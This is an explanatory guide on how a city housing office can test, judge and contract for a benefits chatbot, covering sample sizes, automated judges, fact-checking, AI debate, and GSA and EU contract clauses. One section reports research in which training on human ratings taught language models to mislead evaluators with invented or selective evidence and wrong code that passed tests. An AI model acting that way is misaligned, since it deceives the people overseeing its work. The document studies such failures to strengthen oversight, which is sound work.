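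The housing office could not find 3,137 such cases in its records, so caseworkers would have to write most of them. If writing a case and its correct answer took ten minutes and marking the chatbot's reply took five, the test would take 784 hours. At $50 an hour, it would cost about $39,000, nearly all of the $40,000 that the city and a careful supplier stood to gain from the deal. An AI model could do the marking more cheaply, but it makes mistakes too. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could list exactly the rules that a conversation had broken. When the rules had exceptions, the best model, GPT-5.5, succeeded in only 35.3% of cases.

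It is much cheaper to change what the test has to distinguish. Each plan below keeps both risks at or below 5%.

| Bad chatbot fails | Good chatbot fails | Cases | Failures allowed | Marking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 3,137 | 22 | 261 hours |
| 2% | 0.5% | 523 | 5 | 44 hours |
| 3% | 1.5% | 1,043 | 22 | 87 hours |
| 3% | 1% | 521 | 9 | 43 hours |

Raising the limit on severe failures from 1% to 2% cuts the test by five-sixths. The smaller test would cost about $6,500, including the time for writing cases, but the office could no longer rule out a chatbot that wrongly turns away almost one in 50 of these tenants. That is probably the best available compromise for a small office, as long as it keeps checking after the launch. An office that bought software to decide claims automatically would have good reason to pay for the larger test.

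The last two rows apply to the promise that 97% of answers will be correct. Allowing nine mistakes in 521 answers sets the pass mark at 98.3%, and the supplier may complain that this is more than it promised. But test scores vary by chance, so the office has to demand a little more than 97% in the test to be reasonably sure of 97% in use. If it asked 300 questions and accepted any score of 97% or more, a chatbot that was right only 96.5% of the time would still pass about 39% of the time. The more questions the office asks, the smaller the margin above 97% can be.

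Stopping early can also save work. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to do this while keeping the two risks close to their agreed levels. Under his method, for the 1% and 0.5% rates, the office marks the cases in random order and accepts the chatbot after 585 cases if there are no failures, with 139 more cases required for each failure. It rejects the chatbot as soon as the number of failures exceeds 4.2 plus the number of cases marked so far divided by 139. Testing a good chatbot would take about 1,700 cases on average, a little over half of the 3,137. The office has to adopt the rule before it starts, because stopping whenever the score looks right would undo the protection for both sides.

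### Repeated runs and related questions

All of these calculations assume independent cases. If the office asks 60 questions five times each, it gets 300 answers but not 300 independent cases. A chatbot that misunderstands a question about lodgers will probably misunderstand it every time. The equivalent number of independent answers is

N = (questions × runs) / (1 + (runs − 1) × ρ)

where ρ measures how similar the results of repeated runs are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.5, the 300 answers are worth 100. If it is 1, they are worth 60, and a perfect score supports only "below 4.9%".

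Repeated runs also show whether the chatbot fails on particular questions or at random. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that two systems with the same accuracy can differ completely in this respect. If the housing chatbot always gets questions about lodgers wrong, the supplier can send those questions to staff, but if it gets any question wrong one time in 50, there is no particular subject to send. NIST gives an example from two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered repeated questions more consistently on word problems about tables than on problems about logical validity, but their scores varied more from one question to the next on the table problems.

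The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, and they urged NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guide to testing language models. NIST wrote the guide mainly for technical staff but also invited comments from procurement specialists. Five runs may well be enough, since in *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) a statistical model using five runs per task closely matched results from 80 runs.

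The housing office can make best use of a limited budget by asking as many different questions as possible, once each, and then repeating about 50 of them to see whether the failures are consistent. Only the first answer to each question should count towards the pass mark, because a tenant will usually ask only once.

Reworded questions and invented cases can also be too similar to count as separate tests. If caseworkers write 300 questions by varying 30 situations, a perfect score may show only that the failure rate is below 9.5%, the same limit as for 30 cases. The office should count each question and its rewordings as one case. Several caseworkers should write the severe cases independently, since one person tends to think of similar situations.

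### Several requirements and several attempts

The chatbot has to pass four tests, one for each of the three requirements and one for severe failures. Requiring all four increases the supplier's risk but not the buyer's, because a chatbot that is bad on any one requirement still has at most a 5% chance of passing that test. If a chatbot has a 5% chance of failing each test by bad luck and the tests are independent, it has a 19% chance of failing at least one. With ten requirements, the chance would be 40%. The office can reduce the supplier's risk on each test by using more cases. For the severe set at the 1% and 0.5% rates, cutting that risk from 5% to 1.7% would take roughly 4,000 cases instead of 3,137. It is usually better to set few pass marks and treat the remaining criteria as information.

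The opposite mistake is to search the results for something to complain about. If the office breaks the scores down into 20 groups by language, subject and time of day, and tests each at the 5% level, it should expect one false alarm even if the chatbot treats every group equally well. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses the Benjamini-Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the findings, and labels its secondary analyses as exploratory. The office can do much the same without the mathematics by treating a bad result in one group as a reason to ask new questions about it, not as grounds for refusing to pay.

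Retests increase the buyer's risk of accepting a bad chatbot. A bad chatbot with a 5% chance of passing one test has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five, and with 14 attempts it will more likely than not pass. But a ban on retests would be unfair to a supplier whose good chatbot failed by chance, or who has since fixed the fault. The two sides should therefore agree on a maximum number of attempts before the first one. If they allow two and want to keep the buyer's overall risk at 5%, the risk on each test can be at most 2.5%. Under the simple rule of no failures, each test then needs 368 cases instead of 299.

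A retest has to use the spare set, because the supplier will have seen the old questions by then. It should also cover all four tests, since a supplier can easily fix wrong answers by making the chatbot refer more tenants to staff. The supplier can run its own tests as often as it likes before the official one, and the office should give it the old questions to practise on.

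## Judging answers the buyer cannot judge

Every calculation for the acceptance test depended on somebody marking the chatbot's answers correctly. The housing office can ask its caseworkers to do this, but their time is limited. A small firm that buys a chatbot for tax questions may have nobody who knows the right answers. Its staff can tell whether an answer is clear, polite and confident, but wrong answers can also have these qualities.

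### What persuades people who cannot check

Developers often train language models to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how this training affects people who then judge the answers. They gave 35 experienced readers three minutes to judge each answer about a long text, and ten programming students ten minutes to judge each program. The training barely increased the share of correct answers, but people accepted far more of the wrong ones after it.

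| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, trained on ratings for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Before training, the models often contradicted themselves when they defended a wrong answer, and readers noticed. After training, their arguments were more consistent and used invented or selectively chosen evidence. Their wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the students wrote. A model trained on whether its answers were correct misled people far less often. The models were small and from 2023, and the evaluators had limited time, so a caseworker with more time would probably do better.

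People also misjudge how well a correct answer predicts the next one. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 examples in which a person estimated a model's chance of answering one question correctly, saw how it had answered another, and could then revise the estimate. Seeing a correct answer made people more confident about questions the model then got wrong. One model calculated an economic quantity correctly and then failed at basic arithmetic.

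The researchers used these examples to predict where people would rely on each of eight models. GPT-4 scored best when mistakes mattered little and worst when they mattered a lot, because people expected too much of it. But the high-stakes gap was tiny (0.379 against 0.392 for the best model), and it came from a statistical model of people's beliefs. The examples of misplaced confidence are stronger evidence, and they apply directly to a head of office who has just watched a chatbot answer a dozen questions about savings.

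Studies with newer models still find that people judge poorly without help. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked 475 people to check sentences from Gemini models' answers. The participants could search the web, but only 75.1% of their ratings were correct. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had people question a single AI adviser, Claude Opus 4.5, which argued for a right or a wrong answer. The share who chose correctly was 51.3% before the conversation and 48.8% after. Neither study compared a model before and after training on approval, so they don't show whether the effect Wen and colleagues found has grown or shrunk.

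Presentation also affects how people judge answers. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* relied heavily on an answer's length and formality, and said the work overwhelmed them. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) found that labels saying whether a person or an AI had written an argument swayed people's judgement of its logic more than AI models' judgement. The models, however, were highly confident even when assessing faulty arguments. The housing office can remove the labels at no cost by putting staff and chatbot answers into the same plain format before anyone marks them.

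The buyer should also ask whether the supplier tuned the chatbot on users' ratings. If so, a high approval score from tenants may show only that the chatbot learned to give answers that users rate highly.

### Answers settled in advance

The simplest remedy is to write down the right answer before anyone sees the chatbot's. The office could take 100 closed claims whose decisions a second caseworker or an appeal has confirmed, turn each into a question, and record the decision and the conditions that affect the tenant. A clerk who doesn't know the rules could then do much of the marking by comparing the chatbot's answers with the prepared ones. But the clerk may miss an error on a point the prepared answer doesn't cover, such as a wrong deadline, and old claims are no use where the rules have changed.

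Known cases can test the markers as well. If the office slips 20 answers it knows are wrong into a pile of 300, it can count how many each marker catches. The planted mistakes should be copies of real ones, because invented ones are often easier to spot.

For everything else, experts have to mark at least a random sample. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026, *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*) followed a university team for 12 weeks as it built a chatbot that advises lecturers on teaching. The team planned to have teaching experts rate the chatbot's conversations, but reading each one, deciding which criteria applied, scoring it and justifying the score soon proved too tedious. The developers took over the rating, reasoning that they had learned how the experts would judge, and also used an AI model to score answers.

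An earlier task, writing replies to a simulated lecturer, had also tired the experts. One could manage only two or three conversations at a time before the problems began to repeat. The study covers one team at one university, where the experts trusted the project and were paid by the hour. A city's caseworkers would mark answers on top of their normal work, so the office should plan short sessions and vary the questions.

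The developers also dropped some criteria because nearly every answer got a perfect score on them, so they didn't help tell two models apart. That would be a mistake in an acceptance test, because a buyer needs to know that the chatbot never asks for a bank password, even if every chatbot on the market meets that criterion.

### Automated judges

An automated judge is an AI model that marks another system's answers against written criteria. It can mark thousands of answers overnight for very little money. Its marks match an expert's much more closely in some subjects and languages than in others.

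*HealMed* (2026) compared an automated judge with medical experts on answers to 15 open questions in each of three languages. The judge's scores were within one point of the experts' on 95.6% of answers in Thai, 88.9% in Chinese and 64.4% in Japanese. In Japanese, its scores had almost no relation to the experts' (a concordance of 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement). The exact figures are uncertain with so few questions, but an office that serves Spanish speakers can't assume that a judge it checked in English will work in Spanish.

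In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), a judge based on DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed reasonably well with medical experts (kappa = 0.649). The judge and the experts disagreed mainly about the quality of the Polish and whether an answer was correct.

AI judges can be too harsh or too lenient. In Chinese and Japanese, the one in *HealMed* gave lower marks than the experts did. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked AI-written papers for an exam taken by would-be members of the Polish board that hears disputes over public contracts. It gave higher marks than the official committee did and overlooked many of the legal weaknesses that the committee listed. GPT-4o is now old, but a buyer cannot know in advance whether a newer judge will be too harsh or too lenient.

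*Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) reviews other known faults, including a preference for long answers, answers in a certain position and the judge's own writing. It also cites a study in which criteria written for each question worked better than general ones. This suits the housing office, whose caseworkers can list what the answer to each test question must contain. The judge should also run on a different model from the chatbot's.

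### Correcting the judge's count

Suppose 2% of the chatbot's answers are bad, and the judge flags 90% of bad answers but also 5% of good ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 18 of the 20 bad ones and 49 of the 980 good ones. That makes 67 flagged answers, or 6.7%, more than three times the true rate of bad answers. The chatbot would appear to fall short of the promised 97% correct answers, even though 98% of its answers are correct.

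A lenient judge causes the opposite error. If it catches only half of the bad answers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones, a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time will appear to be wrong 3% of the time, and will seem to keep the promise.

The office can undo the distortion if it knows the judge's error rates. Let b be the true share of bad answers, c the share of bad answers the judge catches, f the share of good answers it wrongly flags, and r the share it reports. The reported share consists of bad answers caught and good answers flagged:

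r = c × b + f × (1 − b)

Solving for b gives

b = (r − f) / (c − f)

In the example, that is (0.067 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05) = 0.017 / 0.85 = 0.02, or 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on the equivalent problem of estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the formula as used here, for a failure rate.

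The formula needs c and f, which cannot be calculated from the judge's output alone. The only way to find them is to have experts mark a sample of the same chatbot's answers and compare their marks with the judge's. A guess is not good enough, because the result is very sensitive to f, the rate at which the judge wrongly flags good answers. If the judge reports 6.7% bad answers and f is 4%, the true share is 3.1%, and the chatbot narrowly misses the 97% requirement. If f is 6%, the true share is 0.8%, and the chatbot meets it.

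*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses this correction. To measure how often two reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points, the researchers had GPT-5.4 compare 65,704 pairs of comments. They first tested it on 164 pairs with known answers. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of 94 different ones. That is a false-match rate of 3.2%, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The sample also contained no pairs in which both reviewers were human, so the researchers had to assume that GPT-5.4 did equally well on those.

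A judge's error rates measured on one system can be badly wrong for another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) had LLM judges mark two models' answers to biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with error rates measured on only one of them put Gemma 33 points behind. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. If the supplier replaces the chatbot's underlying model, the office therefore needs a new expert-marked sample before it can trust the correction.

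If experts have to mark a sample anyway, the office might do better to use their marks alone. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when an AI judge is worth adding in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their condition implies that a judge that can mark unlimited answers, and is equally accurate on good and bad ones, must be right about 85% of the time if half of the answers are bad, but about 98% of the time if only 2% are. They tested seven judges on choosing the better of two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human marking alone, although a judge was accurate enough on an easier set of questions.

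If the housing office's caseworkers mark 300 random answers and 2% are bad, their count has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. Using the same 300 marks to correct the judge in the example widens the margin to about 2.9 points. PPI++, a newer method that Fiedler also tested, starts from the caseworkers' count and adjusts it only slightly towards the judge's. That would narrow the margin to about 1.4 points, roughly the same as if the caseworkers marked another 90 answers.

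So an automated judge adds little to the count when the chatbot is already good, but it is much more useful for finding mistakes. Caseworkers will find 18 bad answers among the 67 that the judge flagged, compared with one or two among 67 picked at random. The office can use the caseworkers' random sample to decide whether the chatbot passes the acceptance test, and use the judge to search the remaining answers for unexpected kinds of error.

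### Checking one small thing at a time

A reader who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to judge part of it. The chatbot might write, "You can claim, because your savings are under $10,000, but you must report your new job within 30 days." A clerk can look up the savings limit and the deadline on the benefits pages, but needs a caseworker to decide whether it follows that the person can claim.

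Jain and colleagues built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into separate claims, searches the web for each, picks out quotations, and then rates each claim and the whole sentence. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. It was right on 87.7% of 1,918 sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of several people.

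People were more accurate than the AI fact-checker on the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest (71.3% against 60.5%). Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Showing people the search results and quotations, without the AI's verdict, raised it to 91.3%. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on the AI too much.

As people gained practice, the quotations stopped helping, and the more directive kinds of help made them less accurate. The study also doesn't show how much splitting into claims contributed, because the fact-checker always did it. But the housing office can easily copy the arrangement. For each doubtful answer, the caseworker sees the relevant passages from the benefits pages and gives her own verdict before she sees the judge's.

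*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes TiCoder, a research tool for programmers that reduces the user's task to confirming examples. The user asks for a program in ordinary words, and a language model writes several versions. TiCoder then proposes a test, made up of an input and its expected output, and asks whether that is what the user meant. It discards the versions that conflict with the reply, then proposes another test. In a study with 15 programmers, those who used TiCoder were significantly more likely to judge AI-written code correctly and found the work less demanding.

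The head of the housing office could answer such questions without reading any code. If the city ordered a benefits calculator, one question might be whether a tenant with exactly $10,000 in savings can claim. She knows that the rule excludes only people with more than $10,000, so she says yes, and the tool discards every version that refuses this tenant. However, a proposed test is informative only if the versions give different results. If none of them accounts for lodgers, a question about lodgers may never come up. The user can also confirm a wrong example, and most buyers would be less able to notice one than the programmers in the study were.

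### Two AIs before a lay judge

In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers while a person who knows less than either decides between them. The hope is that exposing a false argument is easier than defending it. In the most recent large test, Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known developments in science and technology. For each pair, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement in three short turns. Judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate.

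| Judge | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after talking to a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, after a debate and a weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

The gain for people is encouraging but smaller than it looks. Someone guessing between two statements is right half the time. The debate group started at 41%, so a debate that merely confused people into guessing would have raised their score to 50%. The group with a single adviser started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its score. The researchers also asked some judges about a related subject that the debate had not covered, and the judges' score rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a benefit that transfers, but their own statistical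 test gives no evidence that the rise was more than chance.

When similar judges discussed a question as a group, those in the minority were more likely to give up a right answer than to correct a wrong one. Voting without discussion avoids this pressure to agree with the majority.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), every type of judge was more accurate with a debate than with a single adviser. After a debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges given human personas were right 78.5% of the time. Carro and colleagues' summary of earlier work suggests that debate helps most when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, such as the contents of a long text, and that it often adds nothing otherwise.

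A question about housing benefit suits debate fairly well, since both sides can quote the benefits pages and a clerk can check the quotations. The office could use debate to pick out answers that need a caseworker. But it should not use debate to decide whether a supplier gets paid, because lay judges still reach the wrong answer in 30% to 40% of cases.

### Comparing whole pieces of work

Some buyers order a finished product, such as an animation or a set of architectural drawings, which can't easily be split into claims. The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika et al., 2025) measures how well AI agents do this kind of work. It uses real freelance projects, each with the client's brief, the files the freelancer received and the work the freelancer delivered. An AI agent gets the same brief and files. People then compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find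 it at least as good. The score is the share of projects where they say yes.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Scores have improved very fast, but the best system still falls short of the professional on most projects. Judging also gets harder as scores rise, because choosing between two competent floor plans takes much more skill than rejecting a broken file.

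A buyer can use the method by giving a supplier the brief for a job that somebody has already done well, then comparing the two results without knowing which is which. This gives her a standard she could not have written down. She could still miss faults she can't see in either result, such as a wall too thin to carry the roof. The standard may also be too low. A housing chatbot that only matched the office's own staff would miss the 97% requirement.

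### Why people stop checking

All of these methods depend on somebody making the effort to check. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who can do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and accept whatever comes back. She is neither lazy nor biased, and simply weighs her own costs and benefits. Leaving out the cost of redoing the work, she checks if

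chance that the AI is wrong × chance that she notices × what noticing is worth to her > cost of checking

Suppose a caseworker reviews verdicts from the automated judge. Each check takes five minutes, which costs $4.17 at $50 an hour, and she notices 80% of wrong verdicts. If one verdict in ten is wrong, checking is worth her time as long as she values finding a mistake at $52 or more. If only one in 50 is wrong, she has to value it at $260 or more. A mistake could cost a tenant a month's benefit, say $900, so each check is worth $14.40 to the tenant even at the lower error rate. But the caseworker does not lose that money, and she has other work waiting.

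In Huang and colleagues' model, a small change in a supervisor's ability to check the AI's work, or in the AI's quality, can make her switch from careful checking to none. A better AI can therefore produce worse results overall if its supervisors are weak at checking and stop trying. Huang and colleagues illustrate the model with one radiologist's records. With an AI's help, the radiologist took about a third less time but got 15 of 38 cases fully right, compared with 17 when working alone. The AI alone got 14. The two-case drop is too small to prove anything, but it fits the model's prediction.

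The researchers find that an employer who can see checking happen can get more of it by rewarding it directly. The housing office could set aside paid hours for marking and ask caseworkers to support each verdict with a sentence copied from the benefits pages. A caseworker in a hurry can paste in a sentence without reading the answer, so the office should keep adding known wrong answers to the ones being marked and tell the caseworkers that it does.

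## Contract terms and payments that make behaviour enforceable

A caseworker who finds a wrong answer about lodgers can correct it for that tenant. The contract between the city and the supplier determines whether the supplier has to repair the chatbot, how soon, and who pays. If the contract promises only "a chatbot for housing benefit enquiries", the supplier can argue that it delivered one, however often the answers are wrong.

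### What federal agencies could not enforce

US government agencies have signed AI contracts that gave them little to enforce, even though the government has far more lawyers and engineers than a housing office. The Government Accountability Office reviewed 13 AI purchases, reading 44 contracts and other agreements that agencies had awarded between September 2018 and February 2025. Officials at all five agencies it interviewed about their difficulties said they had too little access to experts such as data scientists. On a project to help assess veterans' benefit claims, officials struggled to set criteria for choosing a supplier.

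Project Maven, a defence programme, uses AI to pick out potential targets in images. The Department of Defense first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the technology as quickly as possible. Officials later found that they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliveries they needed for the way they worked. They are now adding performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

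The emergency agency FEMA wanted generative AI to help communities plan for natural disasters. A new contract would have taken too long, so FEMA used an existing one. This limited the AI terms it could add, and it could not require the supplier to test the tool after the award. In another case, a supplier of building-maintenance software added a chatbot that the buying agency had not asked for. A housing office could easily acquire AI the same way, through an update to its case-management software, under a contract with no AI terms.

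GAO chose the 13 purchases for their variety, so they don't show how common these problems are, and much of the evidence is what officials remembered. But officials at all the agencies said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI, and that vetted contract terms would help.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts for much of the federal government, has written such terms in clause GSAR 552.239-7001. The clause took effect on 19 October 2026 after two public drafts. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), it covers purchases of chatbots and other products in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. It overrides the supplier's own terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking. Without that override,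 a supplier could promise stable behaviour in the contract and use its standard terms to reserve the right to change the product.

The table lists the rights that matter most for behaviour, as described by Will (2026) in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* and Zava (2026) in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*.

| Subject | What the government gets | What limits it |
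|---|---|---|
| Testing | It may run its own automated assessments of the system its staff actually use, for truthfulness, bias, safety and other factors it chooses. | The supplier need only make "best efforts" to provide the tools. |
| Suspension | It may stop using the model at any time. | It has to manage without the system. |
| Worsening | The supplier must report a change that materially degrades answers or weakens safeguards within seven days. | The seven days start when the supplier identifies the change. |
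| New model | It can try the successor while the old model still runs, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. | The supplier need only use "reasonable efforts" to arrange this. |
| Records | It can see a summary of the sources the system retrieved, the models it used and the steps it took. | The summary covers only what the system records. |

A supplier that has promised "reasonable efforts" must try, but does not break the contract merely by failing. If the local software company asks the model's developer for early access to a new version and the developer refuses, the company has probably met its obligation. Lawyers usually consider "best efforts" the stronger promise, although American courts often treat the two alike. Zava therefore warns buyers not to read the parallel-access term as a guarantee. A city can accept the same wording and protect itself by adding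 a remedy if the efforts fail, such as a right to leave the contract without charge.

The clause also requires "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and admit uncertainty. Apart from the qualifier "reasonable efforts", this is close to the housing office's first draft, "accurate and know its limits". The clause sets no accuracy rate, so a buyer that copies it still has to add its own measures and thresholds.

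The records may be more useful to a non-expert than they sound. When a tenant gets a wrong deadline, the list of retrieved sources shows which page the chatbot used, so the office can check whether the error came from the page or the chatbot. Under the clause, the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning", but the office doesn't need such an explanation to settle most arguments about who pays.

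### What suppliers objected to

The June 2026 draft would also have required 30 days' written notice before any planned material change, such as replacing the model. Companies that sell to the government replied, in the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), that most of them rent their models. They said they have "no contractual leverage" over the developers and often learn of a change only if the developer publishes release notes. The coalition asked GSA to limit the notice duties to changes that a contractor knows about or could reasonably discover.

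Palantir, which sells data and AI platforms, called it "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for every aspect of how another company's model behaves (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). BSA, which represents software companies, warned that the draft clause would "limit federal access to cutting-edge AI products and services." PSC (2026), a contractors' association, welcomed several of the revisions but asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance burdens.

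The suppliers have a good case when a developer retires a model, since no contract with a reseller can keep that model running. GSA accepted this. When a third party makes the decision, the final clause requires the supplier to pass on the developer's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor as soon as it is available. This can still leave enough time for the 30-day trial period. Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November, so a supplier that took all five business days to pass on the news would have left its customers 54 days. If a developer gave only a month's notice, the same delay would leave customers fewer than 30 days.

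The objection is weaker when answers get worse. A supplier can notice this without seeing inside the model by putting the same 200 questions to the chatbot every week and counting the mistakes. It also chose the model and could choose another. The city can't run this test or change the model without the supplier's help, so it seems reasonable for the supplier to carry this risk and charge for it.

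The coalition also suggested that GSA itself negotiate terms with the large model developers and publish a list of those that accept them. This would help cities even more than federal agencies. A single housing office has no influence over a large developer, but the members of the GovAI Coalition might have some if they all asked for the same terms.

Another complaint was that the June draft left the consequences for suppliers open-ended. It made them liable for the cost of removing a system that broke the draft's rules on bias, up to a percentage that each contracting officer would fill in later. It also didn't say how long a supplier would have to fix the fault, and the coalition proposed 30 or 60 days. The final clause caps the liability at 25% of the order, which is $45,000 on a $180,000 chatbot.

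People outside the industry also worried about vague wording in the clause, which lets the government assess models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, said this could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*). Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology praised the final clause as a significant improvement, but said it still left officials some room to coerce a supplier.

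A supplier can hardly price the risk of failing a test if the buyer may invent the criteria later. The housing office can avoid this problem by writing its frozen criteria and thresholds into the contract while keeping the test questions secret.

### A warning that depends on the supplier looking

The seven-day notice has a flaw that matters more to a small buyer. Read literally, the term rewards suppliers for not testing, because the deadline runs from the day the supplier identifies a change. A supplier that tests its chatbot every week will have bad news to report that it could have avoided by never testing.

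The housing office can correct this by requiring the test itself. Every week, the supplier would ask the chatbot 50 agreed questions and send the office all the answers. A missing report would then be a breach. The supplier would still control the warning, and could tune the chatbot to those 50 questions, so the office needs its own sample to compare with the reports. Suppose the supplier reports 2% wrong answers and caseworkers find 18 wrong in 300 real conversations. If the true rate were 2%, the chance of finding that many would be less than one in 10,000, so the reported rate is very unlikely to hold for real conversations.

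Even without access to the model, the office can act on what it finds. It can rewrite a benefits page that the chatbot keeps misreading, change the warning that tenants see, or have the supplier instruct the chatbot to send every question about lodgers to staff. The last option needs a term in the contract, because only the supplier can change the chatbot's instructions.

The right to suspend the whole chatbot is the simplest of these powers and the easiest to lose in practice. If the city has cut its phone staff, suspending the chatbot would leave tenants with nobody to ask, and the supplier will know this when the two sides argue about a repair. Keeping enough trained staff to reopen the phone line within a few days is expensive, but without them the city can hardly use its right to suspend.

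### Europe's model clauses

Public buyers in the EU have had model clauses for longer. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published a set in 2023 and revised it in March 2025. It has one version for systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter one for other systems. A system that assesses whether people qualify for public benefits is high-risk under the Act, while a chatbot that only explains the rules may not be. The housing chatbot tells individual tenants whether they can claim, so a European city would be wise to start from the high-risk version.

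The EU clauses cover how the supplier should work in much more detail than GSA's. The stricter version requires risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging and human oversight. The supplier must cooperate with audits and help the public body explain individual decisions to the people they affect. The parties also set the required accuracy in an annex, where the office's 97% would go. GSA's clause is more specific about what happens when a model changes, with its 30 and 15 days of parallel access.

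Neither text would be enough for the housing office. The EU clauses deliberately leave acceptance, payment, delivery dates and liability to the main contract. A supplier could therefore agree to an accuracy level in the annex and lose no money for missing it, unless the main contract set a financial consequence. GSA's clause has been in force for less than two months, so there is almost no evidence of how suppliers behave under it.

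The housing office could borrow from both and attach a consequence to each duty.

| If this happens | The supplier must | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| A week ends | Send all answers to the 50 agreed questions | The city pays nothing extra for that month. |
| The chatbot misstates a page that is correct | Fix the fault within five working days at its own cost | The city may switch off that subject and pay less. |
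| The city asks to switch off a subject | Send those questions to staff within one working day | The city may suspend the chatbot without paying for it. |
| The developer announces a new model | Pass on the notice within five working days and open the new model for 30 days' testing | The city may leave without charge. |
| A page was out of date | Help trace which tenants saw the wrong answer | The city pays for the tracing and bills the supplier. |

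In the last case the city also has to correct the page and compensate the tenants, because keeping the pages current was its responsibility.

### How large the bonus has to be

The penalties in the table apply to failures that somebody notices, but the city can't see most of the supplier's work. The supplier might read hundreds of failed trial conversations or only a dozen. The city can't pay for careful reading directly, but it can pay for passing the acceptance test, which careful reading makes more likely.

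Suppose careful work costs the supplier an extra c and raises its chance of passing from p₀ to p₁. The city pays a fixed fee in any case and a bonus B if the chatbot passes. Careful work earns the supplier an average bonus of p₁B, less the extra cost c. Careless work earns it p₀B. It is therefore worth working carefully only if

p₁B − c ≥ p₀B

which gives

B ≥ c / (p₁ − p₀)

The size of the bonus needed depends on how much careful work raises the chance of passing. If careful and careless work both passed 90% of the time, a supplier would earn the same average bonus for either, however large the bonus was. In the table, careful work costs an extra $100,000 and passes 90% of the time.

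| | Blunt test | Sharper test |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that careless work passes | 60% | 20% |
| Smallest bonus that makes careful work pay | $333,333 | $142,857 |
| Average bonus a careful supplier earns | $300,000 | $128,571 |

The sharper test makes careful work much cheaper to buy. Suppose the basic work costs another $60,000, so that a careful job costs $160,000 and is worth $200,000 to the city, as in the earlier example of two suppliers. Under the blunt test, the average bonus is $300,000, which is more than the chatbot is worth. To bring the average payment down to $160,000, the city would have to charge the supplier $140,000 to take the job, and few small companies could or would pay that. Under the sharper test, adding a fixed fee of $31,429 to the bonus brings the average payment to $160,000, which leaves $40,000 for the two sides to share.

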